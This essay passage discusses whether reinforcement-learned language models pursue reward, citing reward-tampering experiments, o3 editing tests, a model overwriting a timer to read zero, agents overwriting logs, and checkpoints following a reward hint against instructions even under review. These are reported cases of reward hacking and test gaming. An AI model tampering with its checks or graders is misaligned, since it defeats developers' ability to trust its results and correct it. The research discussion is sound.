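As evidence, Turner cited an Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards tampering with its own reward function. Claude tampered with it in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner also argued that a model's written reasoning can't settle whether it ultimately wants reward. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, describing a means to some other goal, or stating what it ultimately wants.

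Several people disagreed with Turner or doubted that the distinction matters. One thought OpenAI's o3 wants to "solve the task" in a sense closer to reward than to what people intend, because tampering with the tests counts as solving it, but didn't expect o3 to seize the reward circuit itself. Another used "get reward" to mean doing whatever would make an untampered reward function give a higher value, and asked what practical difference it would make if a model wanted the literal number. A third found it quite plausible that models do want the number, much as some people take drugs.

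Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "reward". Suppose an agent writes the expected answers into its programs but always leaves an open log alone. Even if they agreed about everything the agent would ever do, Turner would say it doesn't pursue reward, and the person who had an untampered reward function in mind would say it does.

In another example from the discussion, a model that had to make a program run faster overwrote the timer so that it showed zero. This is reward tampering if the timer counts as part of the reward function, and specification gaming if the timer only supplies an input to it, but the choice of description changes nothing about the model.

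The rest of the dispute is about behaviour. Turner predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that tries to influence its reward signal and, in more than 70% of varied cases, chooses a higher signal over a completed task when it can't have both. Turner now thinks such a model is more likely than the 2022 essay suggested, because language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning starts. The contrastive-belief study of o3 doesn't test this prediction, since its documents never put the grader and the recorded score in conflict. Protecting the log matters much more if the agent would rather have a 1 recorded there than a pass.

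### Forecasting without targets

Developers could avoid all these questions if they stopped talking about targets. They would define a class of inputs, run the model on a sample from that class, and forecast how often the model will take each action.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple task given to o3 checkpoints, in which a hint in the prompt suggested that an odd number would earn more reward, contrary to the direct instruction. Later checkpoints followed the hint more often, including when it called the quantity a "score" or a "grade". The model didn't follow the hint when the quantity was something to avoid, such as a "cost" or a "loss". The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time when warned that a human would review its reasoning.

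These results support forecasts about similar prompts without any theory of what the model wants. This is useful because one co-author says of the late checkpoint that "we can't tell what it is", referring to whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would be foolish to reveal itself so openly. The co-author replied that the model might correctly expect nobody to retrain it over a toy task.

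Forecasts of this kind are easy to check, and they apply equally well to an agent with one target, an indefinite target or none. Developers can also calculate the margin of error. If an agent overwrites none of 1,000 randomly chosen open logs, they can be 95% confident that its true overwrite rate for that class is below about 0.3%. That still allows up to about 3,000 overwritten logs in a million similar cases, and the bound doesn't apply to classes they didn't sample.

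Dropping targets makes it harder to forecast those other classes. The forecaster went from 50% to 90.5% after one overwritten log because they assumed that the agent's choices in different cases had a single cause. Someone who keeps only a separate rate for each class has no reason to let one rate affect another. Statistics can partly replace that assumption. If models that overwrite logs usually edit tests too, a developer who sees one behaviour can expect the other. But finding such a pattern requires data on many models, and it may not hold for a model trained in a new way.

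Rates also don't explain why an agent follows flawed graders, which developers need to know when they retrain it. The agent might trust the tests, or it might just want to pass them. Prompts stating that the test is wrong would distinguish the two, and someone who rejects targets can describe them as two patterns of behaviour. But it is hard to see why anyone would think to try such prompts without first wondering what the agent was trying to do.
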